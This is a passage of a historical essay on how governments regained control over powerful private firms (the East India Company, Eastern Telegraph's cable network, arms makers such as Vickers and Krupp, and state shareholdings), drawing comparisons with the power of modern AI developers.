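| 1773 | Regulating Act | Sole choice of Bengal's government, since ministers now helped to pick a governor-general and council; privacy, since it had to send ministers copies of political dispatches from India |
| 1784 | India Act | Independent direction of its territories, which came under a six-man Board of Control that changed with the government; permission to make conquests |
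| 1813 | Charter renewal | Its monopoly of trade with India; any claim to sovereignty over its territories, which the act assigned to the Crown |
| 1833 | Charter renewal | Its last monopoly, the China tea trade, and with it its business as a trader; remaining independence from the Board of Control |
| 1858 | Transfer to the Crown | Its territories, its administration and its army |

The early steps had less effect in India than they appeared to have on paper. Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, kept intervening in Indian conflicts after the ban on conquest. Parliament had demanded his removal in 1782, and the directors had agreed but then changed their minds because he was winning a war. Edmund Burke led his impeachment, and a seven-year trial ended in his acquittal in 1795. A more ambitious bill in 1783 would have replaced the company's directors with a council that ministers appointed.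 The House of Lords rejected it, and the government then fell.

One reason for the delay was that many legislators had money in the company. Common Dreams, summarising an essay that Dalrymple published in August 2026, reports that about 40% of members of Parliament held shares in the company and more than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point. But Parliament extended the charter for only twenty years at a time, and UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* describes how each renewal took away more of the company's commercial rights. The Crown did not take over India directly until 85 years after the Regulating Act, following the Indian Rebellion of 1857. The company dissolved in 1874.

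### Why company-states fell

Phillips and Sharman argue that combining profit with rule first made these companies strong and later destroyed them. Trading posts could pay for themselves, but provinces needed soldiers, judges and tax collectors, whose cost reduced dividends. From the mid-eighteenth century, European wars spread to Asia just as the Mughal empire, which had protected the English company, was breaking up. Both changes made armies larger and more expensive.

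By 1650 the Dutch East India Company had 150 ships and 15,000 men, and it had taken many of Portugal's Asian strongholds. By the late eighteenth century its governor in Batavia (now Jakarta) ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. But for most of that century, governing its territories cost more than its trade brought in. The Dutch state took the company over in the 1790s, when it was effectively bankrupt, and later ran its territories as a colony. Bengal's taxes and loans from Parliament saved the English company from the same collapse, but it lost its independence as a result.

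During the nineteenth century European governments also learned to recruit salaried officials by examination, suppress piracy and run distant territories themselves, so they no longer needed companies as intermediaries. When Germany and others revived company rule in the 1880s, the results were poor. The German New Guinea Company's rule, for example, lasted from 1885 to 1899.

Colley's main criticism is that the book makes large claims for organisations that were often puny. Six of every ten men the Royal African Company sent out died in their first year. If only two or three companies ever mattered much, it is hard to separate the general reasons for their success from the circumstances of each. The argument about decline seems safer, because both strong and weak companies lost their powers of government as states grew more capable.

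Srivastava went through the records of 16,740 meetings of the English company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, and found that the company's account of its own authority changed. In 1698, when it petitioned Parliament against a rival, it defended its "rights, privileges, and inheritances", which the Crown had given it. By 1773 the directors spoke only of rights. She links the shift to diplomacy. Each peace negotiation forced the company to state what it ruled and on what basis, and after Bengal, which it had won by force and received from the Mughals, it could do so without mentioning the English Crown. She counts more directors' meetings with company sovereignty on the agenda around the peace settlements of 1753 and 1765.

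The count peaks in 1773, but that peak is weaker evidence because a company facing regulation will talk about its rights whatever it believes about sovereignty. The earlier rises are harder to explain this way, and Hastings openly claimed that the company's authority in Benares came from Mogul custom rather than any British act. Srivastava concludes that this claim, as well as the misgovernment that earlier historians stress, pushed Parliament towards insisting that sovereignty has a single owner. The two explanations are compatible. Parliament had a motive to act by the 1770s, but for decades afterwards it lacked the means to run India.

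### How well does the comparison fit AI developers?

Several writers now apply this history to AI. Caplan and Mateen, in *Global health suffers when corporate AI sovereigns reign*, stress that the Crown and the company both gained for more than a century, but that by the middle of the eighteenth century the company was increasingly working against the Crown's aims. *The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that frontier AI laboratories are repeating the company's path from trading to governing, because they supply systems that many countries cannot audit, copy or refuse. Marcuzzi and Terzi write mainly about space but think the same dynamics may apply to AI. Dalrymple's essay draws a hopeful lesson, because states brought even a corporation with an army under control, but he doubts that present governments have the courage to do the same.

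The comparison between the East India Company and AI developers is weakest on military force. At its peak the company had over 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British army, and nobody has authorised an AI developer to wage war. Dalrymple concedes this, and in his earlier book he called modern corporations "tame beasts" beside the company. But he points out that in June 2025 the US Army commissioned technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, as reserve officers. Their commissions put them in the government's chain of command, whereas the company's officers answered to its directors.

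Phillips and Sharman conclude in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020) that companies stopped being independent actors in international politics once states monopolised war. Colley disagrees, and suggests that a company such as Huawei doesn't need aircraft carriers if its technology lets it control or disable other people's. This is the strongest argument for a modern company-state, but it requires that the company can use that power against its home government's wishes. So far, neither Huawei nor any AI developer has shown that it can.

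The comparison fits nearly as poorly on territory. After 1765 the company taxed people in Bengal, and a farmer there could not choose a different tax collector. *The Invisible Charter* would argue that a country whose hospitals and ministries run on one foreign model cannot easily leave either, but that country can still switch suppliers.

The East India Company's independence owed a great deal to distance. A governor could start and finish a war in the ten months it took to send a question from London and receive the answer. Anthropic, by contrast, complied with the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 within hours, and its offices, staff and bank accounts are all within reach of American courts. But a government can still know little about what a laboratory is doing. Parliament had the same problem with India and responded by demanding copies of the dispatches. A rule requiring developers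 to report on their models would do roughly the same.

The English company held a legal monopoly, so for most of its history a minister who quarrelled with it had no other company to turn to. The modern state has more choice in AI. As The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026) observes, no company has a monopoly yet, and several American developers are close enough to one another for Washington to play them off against each other. SpaceX's position is much closer to the English company's. Marcuzzi and Terzi calculate that it launched close to 80% of the mass the world sent to orbit in 2025.

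The comparison is most useful on the question of rescue. The crisis of 1772 gave Parliament its first real hold over the company, because the company needed something only the state could provide. AI developers with heavy costs and uncertain profits could end up in the same position. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes using such a moment to turn both firms into public agencies, with research run like the national laboratories and computing run like a utility. Lord North settled for much less, partly because he could not risk the company's collapse. The US government would have a stronger bargaining position if one developer failed alone, since competitors could hire its staff and buy its models. If several failed together, its position would be closer to North's.

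Political influence may be the best reason to take the analogy seriously, because it does not depend on armies or distance. A government that believes it is in a race hesitates to restrain its own leading company. Marcuzzi and Terzi show this for the East India companies, whose governments feared losing ground to rivals, and see it again in American dependence on SpaceX. People in Washington use the same reasoning when they argue that regulating AI developers would hand the lead to China.

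They suggest using government contracts as Parliament used the charter, attaching new conditions at each renewal. The East India Company had to ask Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years because its powers expired. OpenAI and Anthropic have ordinary corporate charters with no end date, and most of their customers are private, so Washington would have less bargaining power at a contract renewal than Parliament had in 1813.

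## What happened when private firms owned the world's telegraph cables?

The British government took over the rule of India from the East India Company in 1858, and within about fifteen years it depended on another private company to communicate with India. Before the 1840s a letter from Britain took five to eight months to get there. By the early 1870s a telegram took hours, usually over a submarine cable that belonged to John Pender, a Scottish textile merchant. Pender merged several of his cable firms into the Eastern Telegraph Company in 1872 and kept adding others. Müller and Tworek's *'The telegraph and the bank'* reports that by 1898 Eastern and its associated companies owned over 50,000 miles of submarine cable, about a third of the world's total.

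### Why the cables were British and private

Submarine cables were privately owned partly because the British state took over telegraphy on land. In 1868 Parliament authorised the Post Office to buy Britain's inland telegraph lines. Müller and Tworek explain that this gave cash to investors who still wanted to profit from telegraphy, and submarine cables were the obvious remaining investment.

British firms also controlled most of the supply chain. Submarine cables needed an insulator that survived seawater, and the best one was gutta-percha, a Southeast Asian tree gum that British merchants could get cheaply through the empire. Until the 1890s nearly all submarine cable factories stood on the Thames. Pender had helped found Telcon, the largest manufacturer. In the mid-1890s British firms owned 24 of the world's 30 cable ships. A foreign government that wanted its own line usually had to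 buy the cable in London, and often hired British technicians to run it.

Companies also needed a government's permission to bring a cable ashore. Because cables were expensive to lay and often failed, governments commonly granted landing licences with a monopoly of 20 to 30 years. Pender collected these licences. According to *Communication and empire* (Winseck and Pike, 2008), by 1873 he held exclusive rights in much of South America for periods of 25 to 60 years, and competitors had to join him or stay out.

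By the usual count, British owners held about two-thirds of the world's cable length in 1892 and about 56% in 1908. Headrick and Griset (2001), in *Submarine Telegraph Cables*, attribute the early near-monopoly to Britain's industry, its rich capital market, and a merchant fleet and empire that supplied customers.

### How the government got its way with firms it did not own

Cable companies built lines where there was demand, so the British government paid for lines to places with little traffic, such as coaling stations on remote islands. Winseck and Pike put British subsidies to British cable companies at $13.9 million between 1880 and 1902, with more than half going to Africa.

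In return for its money, the British government typically required companies with strategic cables to employ only British staff, keep the line out of offices controlled by foreign governments, give official messages priority and let the government take over the stations in wartime. These terms were in writing before the government needed to use them. The Pentagon had no comparable terms with SpaceX in 2022.

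From 1899, during the South African War, British military censors supervised telegrams to and from southern Africa, including at Aden on the eastern route, and stopped private messages in code. Every imperial power in Africa relied on three affiliates of Eastern, so the censorship also applied to officials and merchants from France, Germany and Portugal, whose governments had also been subsidising those companies.

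In 1902 an official committee under Lord Balfour of Burleigh reviewed the arrangement and mostly approved of it. The committee praised the companies' service to British commerce and strategy and opposed buying them out. It wanted every important colony and naval base to have one cable to Britain that touched only British or friendly neutral territory, and it was content to let commerce decide the other routes. *The Cable Services*, a newspaper report from April 1902, lists the gaps the committee wanted to fill, including a link from Jamaica to Saint Lucia.

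The committee also rejected subsidies for purely commercial cables, because they would tax everyone for the benefit of a few users. It preferred to bargain for lower prices. According to Auckland Star's *British Cables* (1902), it recommended seeking a cut in rates when Eastern's landing rights came up for renewal at Porthcurno, the Cornish beach where many of the company's cables came ashore. Parliament had used renewals of the East India Company's charter in much the same way.

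### The Pacific Cable

The committee reported just as four governments were finishing their own cable. Sandford Fleming, a Canadian railway engineer, had campaigned since the 1870s for a state-owned line from Canada to Australia and New Zealand. He and his allies thought the private routes insufficient for several reasons.

Eastern controlled the whole route from Britain to Australia and charged high prices. A telegram from Canada to Australia had to cross the Atlantic and then most of the Old World, passing through Egypt and the Dutch East Indies. In the shallow Mediterranean, an enemy could easily have pulled up the cable. Canada also hoped that a direct line would create trade with Australia, but no company wanted to lay one because it would have very few customers along the way. Eastern's managing director, James Anderson, said in 1887 that there was "not even a sandbank on which to catch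 fish".

Eastern did not want to build the cable or have anyone else build it. Winseck and Pike describe its opposition as staunch and call the project the only real deviation, before radio, from the British policy that the state should not compete with private firms in world markets. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand shared the cost. The cable opened in 1902 and completed the All Red Line, a telegraph route around the world that came ashore only on British territory and was named after the colour of the empire on maps.

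The governments' cable failed as a business because traffic never came close to covering the cost of laying it, but the project did affect Eastern. While the governments were planning their line, the company extended its own cables from South Africa across the Indian Ocean to Australia, which gave the empire a second route that avoided foreign soil. The threat of a public competitor probably got that cable built sooner than another subsidy would have.

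State-owned lines remained the exception. In 1910 they still made up less than 20% of the world's cables.

### How rivals reacted

France and Germany had good reason to want their own cables. During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when French and British expeditions met on the upper Nile, the French government depended on British telegraph lines for news of its own officers. Censorship during the South African War followed a year later. An American lecturer told naval officers in 1901 that governments had begun planning cables for military use only in the previous ten years, and that this had set off a lively debate in France.

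In 1902 Eastern sold the French state a company with a cable to South America. Eastern had owned the company through a chain of other firms. The company kept separate British and French boards until 1914, and it stayed in the cartel that Eastern ran, sharing revenue and charging the same rates.

When a German firm planned a cable to New York, the British government tried to steer it into the British-led cartel on the North Atlantic. The firm refused and joined a rival group led by the American Commercial Cable Company. German and Dutch investors built lines together in the East Indies, and another German company reached South America by joining Eastern's cartel.

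France and Germany built cables at least partly to counter British power, and Britain's share of total cable length fell as they and the Americans built more. Headrick and Griset find that the new competition was mainly on the North Atlantic, and that Eastern kept its hold elsewhere until the 1920s. Owning cables made Germany more independent, but its ocean cables were still vulnerable because they ran from the North Sea coast through the English Channel.

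### August 1914

British planners had been thinking about those cables since 1911. According to the Naval Submarine League, an American association, the plan was for the Post Office and the navy to cut five German cables in the Channel while the army defended British landing sites against raiders. As its part in the war plan, the privately owned Eastern group agreed to keep spare cable and repair ships at suitable places around the empire.

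On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, the cable ship *Alert* left Dover, and its crew pulled up telegraph cables serving Germany and cut them. Some older accounts name the *Telconia* instead. According to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*, the *Alert* cut off almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world within hours. *CS Alert* (Ashdown, 2021) discusses the operation as a possible early case of offensive cyber.

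Germany could still use radio and the cables of neutral countries, and both gave Britain a chance to intercept its messages. Accounts differ on whether Britain intended this. Cox (2016), the director of the US Navy's historical office, says in *H-002-1* that Britain aimed to force German messages onto radio and other routes. The BBC says that Britain first aimed to silence Germany and saw the intelligence value only afterwards. The BBC's account fits better with the fact that the Admiralty had to improvise a codebreaking office after war broke out. Britain did have censors ready, however. One arrived at Porthcurno on 4 August, before the *Alert* sailed, and another worked in Eastern's office in Hong Kong.

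Britain's biggest success in intercepting cable traffic came in January 1917, when the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico in case the United States entered the war. According to the French online encyclopaedia EHNE, his coded telegram went from Berlin to Copenhagen, then by submarine cable to Newcastle and London, and across the Atlantic to Washington. The British intercepted and decoded it, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

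Ownership mattered less here than one might expect. British censors could read the traffic of two foreign companies because their cables came ashore on British territory. The Danish company Great Northern owned the cable from Denmark to Newcastle. On the Atlantic, the American company Western Union had controlled the oldest British cable firm since 1912.

Germany tried to cut British cables too, with much less success. A German cruiser cut the Pacific Cable at Fanning Island in September 1914, but engineers restored it within weeks. In November a landing party attacked Eastern's station in the Cocos Islands, whose staff, according to Oxford's Museum of the History of Science, had asked for protection and got none. The staff had laid out a fake cable, which the Germans cut, and the station kept working. Before the war, officials had calculated that an enemy would need to cut 49 cables to isolate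 Britain. Companies had laid most of these as duplicates on busy routes for commercial reasons. A strategic planner might have thought the duplicates wasteful, but they helped protect Britain from being cut off.

### Instrument of empire or international business?

Kennedy's *Imperial cable communications and strategy, 1870-1914* (1971) and Daniel Headrick's *The Invisible Weapon* (1991) treat the cables mainly as an instrument of British power and an object of growing competition among the great powers. Winseck and Pike, relying mainly on evidence from the cartels, think this view projects the rivalries of the First World War onto an earlier period when the business was mostly cooperative and multinational.

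Cartels divided markets by agreement between firms, with little regard to nationality. Before anyone had laid a cable to China, Pender and the Danish company Great Northern agreed to divide the coast. Great Northern took everything north of Shanghai, Pender took everything south of Hong Kong, and they shared the revenue in between. On the route from Europe to India, Eastern competed with an older group of landline operators until 1878, then brought most of them into a cartel, including a telegraph department of the British government's India Office. The Ottoman Empire's telegraph service stayed out, and within about fifteen years its share of the traffic fell from 20% to around 1%.

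Winseck and Pike also object to counting cables by the country where a firm registered, because companies changed their nationality when it suited them.

| Company | Nationality it claimed | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Halifax and Bermudas | British, with a British subsidy | Commercial Cable Company, American |
| Direct West India | British, with a British subsidy | Commercial Cable Company, American |
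| United States and Haiti | American | French interests |
| Commercial Pacific | American | Eastern (50%), Great Northern (25%), Commercial (25%) |

When Commercial sought to lay the first American cable across the Pacific, it told Congress that it was all-American. But Eastern and Great Northern held the landing rights in Asia, and they took three-quarters of the company in exchange for access. Müller and Tworek report that the partners destroyed every copy of the contract but one, which they kept in London in a box with six locks. The American government found out about the arrangement in 1921.

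This is a strong objection to the figures for national shares, including the two-thirds and 56% above, but it does not remove the British lead. Winseck and Pike accept that Eastern was plainly British in its capital, directors and technology, and Eastern's group alone held about a third of the world's cable.

Their account better explains what happened in peacetime, including why cables followed trade, why rates stayed high, why some of the colonies were among the worst-connected places in the world, and why French and German challengers so often ended up as Eastern's partners. It also shows how often the government worked for the companies, which the imperial reading tends to miss. When British officials obstructed the German cable to New York, they said they were preventing ruinous competition, but in Winseck and Pike's view they were mainly protecting the Anglo-American Telegraph Company.

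Kennedy and Headrick better explain the lines that no company would have laid unaided and, above all, what happened in 1914. Winseck and Pike's article ends in 1910, before the war. The German companies belonged to the cartels and had agreed shares of the revenue, but this did not protect their cables once Britain was at war. A firm can be international in its ownership and contracts and still have assets within reach of one state's navy and officials. Nobody could have seen how much that mattered from the cartel agreements or a table of cable lengths.

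After the war other governments were less willing to rely on lines that came ashore in Britain, and in 1919 the US Navy backed the founding of an American radio company, RCA. In the 1920s a new short-wave radio service undercut cable prices so badly that Eastern and the other cable companies faced ruin, a threat that Eastern's foreign competitors had not posed. The governments of the empire did not want to lose a network they might need in another war, so in 1928 they arranged a merger of the cable and radio businesses, on condition that the new company stayed under British control and that governments could take it over in wartime. The company later took the name Cable & Wireless, and the British government nationalised it in 1947.

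## Did private arms makers selling across borders change the balance of power?

Once an arms maker sells a weapon, neither the firm nor its government controls what the buyer does with it, whereas a cable company keeps its cable and sells the use of it. Before 1914 the leading exporters of heavy weapons were Krupp in Germany, Schneider in France, and Armstrong and Vickers in Britain. They armed their own governments and also sold to countries that might one day fight those governments.

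Private arms makers sold abroad partly because home orders came in bursts. *Armaments Firms, the State*, a journal article on Edwardian Britain, quotes a complaint to the War Office from Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for Vickers. The firm had spent heavily on enlarging its works during the South African War, but after the war it received "practically no further orders". The War Office gave work to its own factories first. Vickers was left with expensive machinery and skilled men standing idle, and foreign governments had the money to employ them.

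| Maker | Buyer | Weapon | Price | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickers | Japan | Battleship *Mikasa*, ordered in 1898 | £880,000 | Led the Japanese fleet that destroyed a Russian one at Tsushima in 1905 |
| Schneider | Serbia | Field guns, ordered in 1906 | Paid out of a French loan of 95 million francs | Fought the Ottoman army, which had Krupp guns, in 1912 |
| Armstrong | Brazil, which sold it to the Ottoman Empire in 1913 | Battleship *Sultan Osman I* | £2.75 million at resale | Britain seized it in August 1914 |

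Customers of the same firm sometimes fought each other. When Japan defeated China at sea in 1894, both fleets had cruisers from Armstrong's yard. The Belgian forts that fired on the German army in August 1914 had Krupp guns. Basil Zaharoff, the most notorious arms salesman, made his fortune at Vickers, but his best-known deal came earlier. In the 1880s he helped sell a steam-powered submarine to Greece and then two to the Ottoman Empire, which was worried about the Greek one, though none of the boats was much use.

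### Firms that shared patents, factories and markets

In the early 1890s the American engineer Hayward Harvey found a way to harden the face of steel armour plate. In 1894 ten of the main producers, including Vickers, Armstrong, Krupp, Schneider, Carnegie and Bethlehem Steel, formed a syndicate around the process. A later company, Harvey United Steel, held the rights. It was chaired by Albert Vickers and owned in part by British, American, French, German and Italian firms. A navy buying new armour was therefore often paying a group that included its rival's supplier. No country could keep the advantage for long, because the leading makers everywhere could use the same process.

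Vickers had also licensed a time fuse for artillery shells from Krupp in 1902. After the war Krupp claimed royalties on the fuses that British guns had fired at German troops, and in 1926 Vickers paid £40,000 to settle the claim.

Some deals transferred the ability to make weapons. The British firms Armstrong and Vickers helped set up a steel and gun works at Muroran in Japan, joined John Brown in rebuilding Spain's naval yards, ran ventures in Italy, and controlled the Whitehead torpedo works at Fiume in Austria-Hungary. Vickers also contracted to build a gun factory for Russia at Tsaritsyn.

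In April 1914 a member of Parliament asked the Admiralty whether anything stopped such firms from using British inventions for the benefit of foreign powers. According to Hansard (1914), the official record of Parliament, the Admiralty answered that the companies were British in registration, directors and main shareholders, and that foreign branches did not alter British control over them. This was true of the head offices, but location mattered more than ownership, as it had with the cables. When Britain and Austria-Hungary went to war four months later, the factory at Fiume was on Austro-Hungarian soil, making torpedoes for the enemy.

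### Did the firms drive the arms race?

Many people at the time thought so, and their favourite example was H. H. Mulliner. He ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, which belonged to three British shipbuilders and had trouble winning naval orders. From 1906 he told officials that Krupp was expanding its capacity to make heavy guns and mountings, the supply of which limited how fast Germany could build battleships. In March 1909 the government told Parliament that Germany might have 17 modern battleships by the spring of 1912, though it turned out to have nine. After a public campaign, Britain ordered eight battleships in 1909 instead of four.

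Officials ignored the warnings of Mulliner, an arms salesman, for most of three years. By 1909 they had other evidence, including signs that Germany was ordering materials ahead of schedule, so his warnings alone probably do not explain why the government bought more arms. Mulliner lost his job, and his company won more work after it replaced him with an admiral. Clive Trebilcock's *Legends of the British Armament Industry* (1970) disputes the picture of all-powerful arms firms that the affair helped to create.

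Arms makers had influential friends. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a campaign group's account, describes a chart that a British financial journal published in 1911, counting the peers, MPs and bishops on the boards of arms companies. In March 1914 the Labour MP Philip Snowden attacked what he called an international ring of armament firms. Press Association's *The Navy Debate* reports his claim that members of both political parties held its shares. But access does not prove influence over a particular decision. Krupp helped fund the Navy League that campaigned for a bigger German fleet, and it profited from the building programme, but the navy laws of 1898 and 1900, which started the naval race with Britain, came from Admiral Tirpitz and the Kaiser.

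Firms mattered more outside the great powers. In *Rulers, Guns, and Money* (2007), the historian Jonathan Grant argues that arms dealers pursued their own profits, contrary to the older view that they were agents of their countries, and persuaded their governments that arms sales brought prestige and influence. Industrial and banking interests often worked against diplomatic ones. The publisher's description of the book goes further and links the arms trade to an arms race and then to war. That is plausible for the Balkans and South America, where buyers depended on imported weapons, but much less so for Britain and Germany, which built their own fleets.

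Joanna Spear's *The Business of Armaments* (2023), which follows Armstrong and Vickers from 1855 to 1955, finds that the firms had foreign policies of their own. The British government believed in leaving trade alone, and some departments disliked dealing with private firms at all, which left the firms free to pursue them. This freedom could embarrass the government. Early in 1914 Japanese investigators found that a Japanese admiral had taken money connected with Vickers's sale of the battlecruiser *Kongō*. The scandal, which also involved the German firm Siemens, brought down the government of Japan, Britain's main ally in Asia.

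### Exports as diplomacy, and the ships of 1914

France used the trade more deliberately. Its government could stop foreign states from raising loans in Paris, and so require a borrower to buy French weapons. Austria-Hungary wanted Serbia to order its guns from Škoda, an Austro-Hungarian firm. Serbia instead took a French loan and bought guns from Schneider, a French firm, which made it less dependent on Austria-Hungary. In this case Schneider and the French government had the same interest.

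The Ottoman Empire bought arms from both German and British companies. Krupp supplied much of its artillery, and a German general advised its army. A British admiral advised its navy, and British yards built its battleships. By the summer of 1914 Armstrong had nearly finished the *Sultan Osman I* and Vickers was completing the *Reşadiye*. At the start of August Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, had both ships seized.

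The Ottoman public had helped pay for the seized warships through subscriptions and was furious. Germany took advantage of this anger by giving the Ottoman navy two German warships that had just escaped the British in the Mediterranean. But the seizure probably did not decide which side the empire took, because its leaders were already negotiating a secret alliance with Germany, which they signed on 2 August.

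Britain also bought a battleship that Armstrong was building for Chile. All three ships fought the German fleet at Jutland in 1916. Germany similarly took over two cruisers that a German yard was building for Russia, and these fought at Jutland too. Foreign customers had paid for these warships, but each joined the navy of the country that built it because it was still in the yard when war broke out.

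### The American inquiry

After the war, the members of the League of Nations agreed in its covenant that private arms manufacture was "open to grave objection", but no international ban followed. In the United States, suspicion grew that arms makers and bankers had drawn the country into the war for profit. In April 1934 the Senate set up a seven-member committee to investigate, led by Gerald Nye, a North Dakota Republican who opposed American involvement in foreign wars. According to *Merchants of Death*, an account by the Senate's historical office, the committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and Pierre du Pont of the chemical company. David Shorten notes in *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924* that the committee concentrated on wars in South America and the rearming of Germany, though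 people remember it for its questions about America's entry into the war in 1917.

The Nye Committee (1936) reported that almost every American arms company it investigated had at times used methods that amounted to bribing foreign officials. Salesmen also exploited their customers' fears. One wrote that in his business "a fellow has to wish for trouble to make a living". When machine guns were scarce, an agent could press Bolivia to order quickly by threatening to sell them to Paraguay instead. A Boeing agent sold ten aircraft to the regional government at Canton and reported that this was "quite a stimulant" to sales to Canton's rival, the recognised Chinese government at Nanking.

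John Ball, a director of the British dealer Soley Armament, wrote in a letter that a large sale from his stocks could alter the balance of power among the smaller states. He had reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to impress a business partner. His claim also covered only small states, and according to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014), he could not risk breaking British export law with very large shipments.

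The evidence on Germany was more serious because it involved a great power. The peace treaty of 1919 banned Germany from making and exporting arms. In 1924 du Pont and Nobel, a British explosives company, knew that German firms were breaking the ban on military powder, but nobody told the State Department. Du Pont officials explained that the British and German chemical companies had close commercial ties. Later United Aircraft licensed a German company to make its aircraft engines. The committee concluded that such licences undid the embargo in practice. German submarines in the First World War had also used patents licensed from the American company Electric Boat.

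The companies also lobbied against disarmament. An agent for American shipbuilders claimed credit for the failure of the 1927 naval conference at Geneva, when three yards had $53.7 million of cruiser orders at stake, but his claim is weak evidence of what he achieved. The committee accepted that its evidence did not show arms makers alone had started any war. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the committee found ample proof of wartime profits but little support for the theory of a conspiracy.

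The committee's work on shipbuilding attracted less attention, but it bears more closely on mobilizable power. The US Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) describes a lawsuit in which the government accused Bethlehem Steel of overcharging for ships in the First World War. The court-appointed official who examined the case found no fraud. He reasoned that the government could have seized Bethlehem's shipyards, but it needed the organisation that ran them and could not compel that organisation to work. It had therefore paid the price Bethlehem asked, which gave the company an average profit of about 22%. He defended this profit as reasonable by citing the profits of 25% to 37% on peacetime cruisers that the committee had made public.

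All seven senators wanted strict regulation. Four of them, including Nye, also recommended that the government own enough plant to build all its warships and make its armour plate, heavy shells, powder, rifles and machine guns. They argued that companies would evade profit limits, and that controlling firms' dealings abroad would amount to running them anyway. They left out aircraft because the technology was still changing quickly. The other three senators expected towns with government arms factories to press for constant orders, which would encourage armament. They also feared that, with no private manufacturers to call on, the country would have too little capacity in a war unless it kept the public plants running at wasteful levels.

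Congress did not nationalise the industry. The Senate cut off the committee's money early in 1936, after Nye suggested that President Wilson had withheld information from Congress before it declared war. But the inquiry helped to produce the neutrality laws. The 1935 act banned arms sales to countries at war, made exporters register, and set up a board to license exports. The embargo applied to attacked countries as well as their attackers, and in November 1939 Congress lifted it so that Britain and France could buy American weapons.

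### The British answer on nationalization

Britain appointed a royal commission in February 1935, partly because the American hearings had implicated Vickers. More than fifty organisations sent submissions in favour of banning the private arms trade. David Lloyd George and Christopher Addison, who had both run arms production in the First World War, asked for a state monopoly. Addison argued that private firms had failed to produce enough munitions until the state took control in 1915.

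The companies' own evidence did little to help their case. Harry McGowan, the chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries, said he had no objection to selling to both sides in a war, and added, "I am not a purist in these things." Two commissioners spent a few hours on the files of Vickers-Armstrongs, the company formed when the two rivals merged their arms businesses in 1927. They found that the company had gone along with a plan to offer a foreign head of state a £50,000 bribe, which was never paid. The commission did not examine any other company's files.

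It nevertheless unanimously rejected a state monopoly, which it thought possible but undesirable. According to United Press Association's *British Findings*, its reasons included the special reserve of labour a state industry would need and the danger of bringing arms into party politics. It proposed instead that the government take responsibility for the whole trade, expand its own factories until they could make every type of weapon, limit profits, tighten export licensing, and prepare to take control of the industry in wartime. It also wanted a minister for arms supply.

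The government welcomed the commission's rejection of a monopoly but accepted little else. It agreed to require specific licences for exporting military aircraft, bayonets, swords and lances. In the Commons debate (Hansard, 1937), the Labour MP Philip Noel-Baker calculated that it had accepted "one half of one-fifth" of one of the ten proposals. Kingsley Griffith, another opposition MP, pointed out that the commission had rejected a monopoly because it had an alternative, which the government had now rejected too. The government did not create a Ministry of Supply until 1939.

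### Why governments kept letting them sell

Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, was the industry's main defender inside the government. He even defended past sales to Turkey, whose troops had used British weapons against British soldiers at Gallipoli, arguing that an army benefits from knowing its enemy's weapons. The Spectator (1936) gave the better argument, that a country needs far more arms factories and skilled workers in war than in peace, and foreign orders helped to maintain the surplus in peacetime.

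Suppose a country buys guns for four battleships a year and would need guns for twelve a year in wartime. If its one arms maker sells only to its own government, the company will keep enough plant for four. If foreign customers order guns for another four, the company will keep enough plant for eight, and the government can take all of that capacity in a war. But after ten years of peace, foreign navies will have guns for forty ships, while the home government will have gained the capacity to arm four more a year. Whether the exports leave the home country better off depends on who the customers were and how long the war lasts.

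The American War Department knowingly accepted the bargain. The Nye Committee quoted one of the department's generals, who thought that keeping du Pont in the business of making military powder was vastly more important than protecting manufacturing secrets. The committee thought this absurd, because the United States was giving away its military advantages to preserve the firms that produced them. American officials now face a similar choice over exports of advanced AI chips.

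British experience supports both sides. The export trade left Britain with large private yards and three extra battleships in 1914, but Addison's evidence suggests that the reserve capacity was far too small for the war that followed. The clearest gain went to the United States, where French and British orders in 1939 and 1940 paid for large extensions to the engine works of Pratt & Whitney, part of United Aircraft, before the American government was buying on the same scale.

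Japan is the clearest case of exports changing the balance among great powers. All four of its modern battleships at Tsushima were British-built, and its victory there established it as a great power. Britain was content with this because it had been allied with Japan since 1902 and both were wary of Russia. Vickers also supplied the plans for the *Kongō*, and Japanese yards built three more ships of the same class. But the alliance ended in 1923, and in the Second World War these ships fought against Britain and the United States.

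## What does a government gain by buying shares in a strategic firm?

When British ministers rejected a state arms monopoly in 1937, the government already owned most of an oil company. It had bought the shares in 1914 to secure fuel for the navy, and had mostly left the managers alone. Buying shares costs less than buying a whole firm and meets less opposition, so it appeals to governments that depend on a company but don't want to run it.

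An ordinary share usually gives its owner both cash-flow rights, through dividends and resale, and control rights, through votes. Companies can separate the two. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but has around 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Some preferred shares pay a fixed dividend and carry no vote. A golden share carries a veto or a board seat but almost no claim on profits, and the Chinese government holds such stakes in several technology companies. The percentage a government owns is therefore a poor guide to what it can make a company do.

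### Suez and Anglo-Persian Oil

In November 1875 Benjamin Disraeli's government bought the Egyptian ruler's 44% of the Suez Canal Company for about £4 million, which it borrowed from the Rothschild bank. Most ships using the canal were British. But the company's rules limited each shareholder to ten votes, and the Egyptian ruler had already signed away the dividends until 1894, so Britain received interest from him instead. It also got three seats on the French-dominated board. The shares later proved very profitable, but Britain gained real control of the canal only when its army occupied Egypt in 1882.

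By 1914 the Royal Navy was building battleships that burned only oil, but Britain had plenty of coal and almost no oil of its own. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company had found oil in south-western Persia (now Iran) but was short of money, and the Admiralty feared that Royal Dutch Shell, a larger rival with foreign links, would absorb it. *Oil for British Navy*, a newspaper report from July 1914, gives another reason for buying shares in the company. With its own supply on the Persian Gulf, the Admiralty could bargain harder with other sellers.

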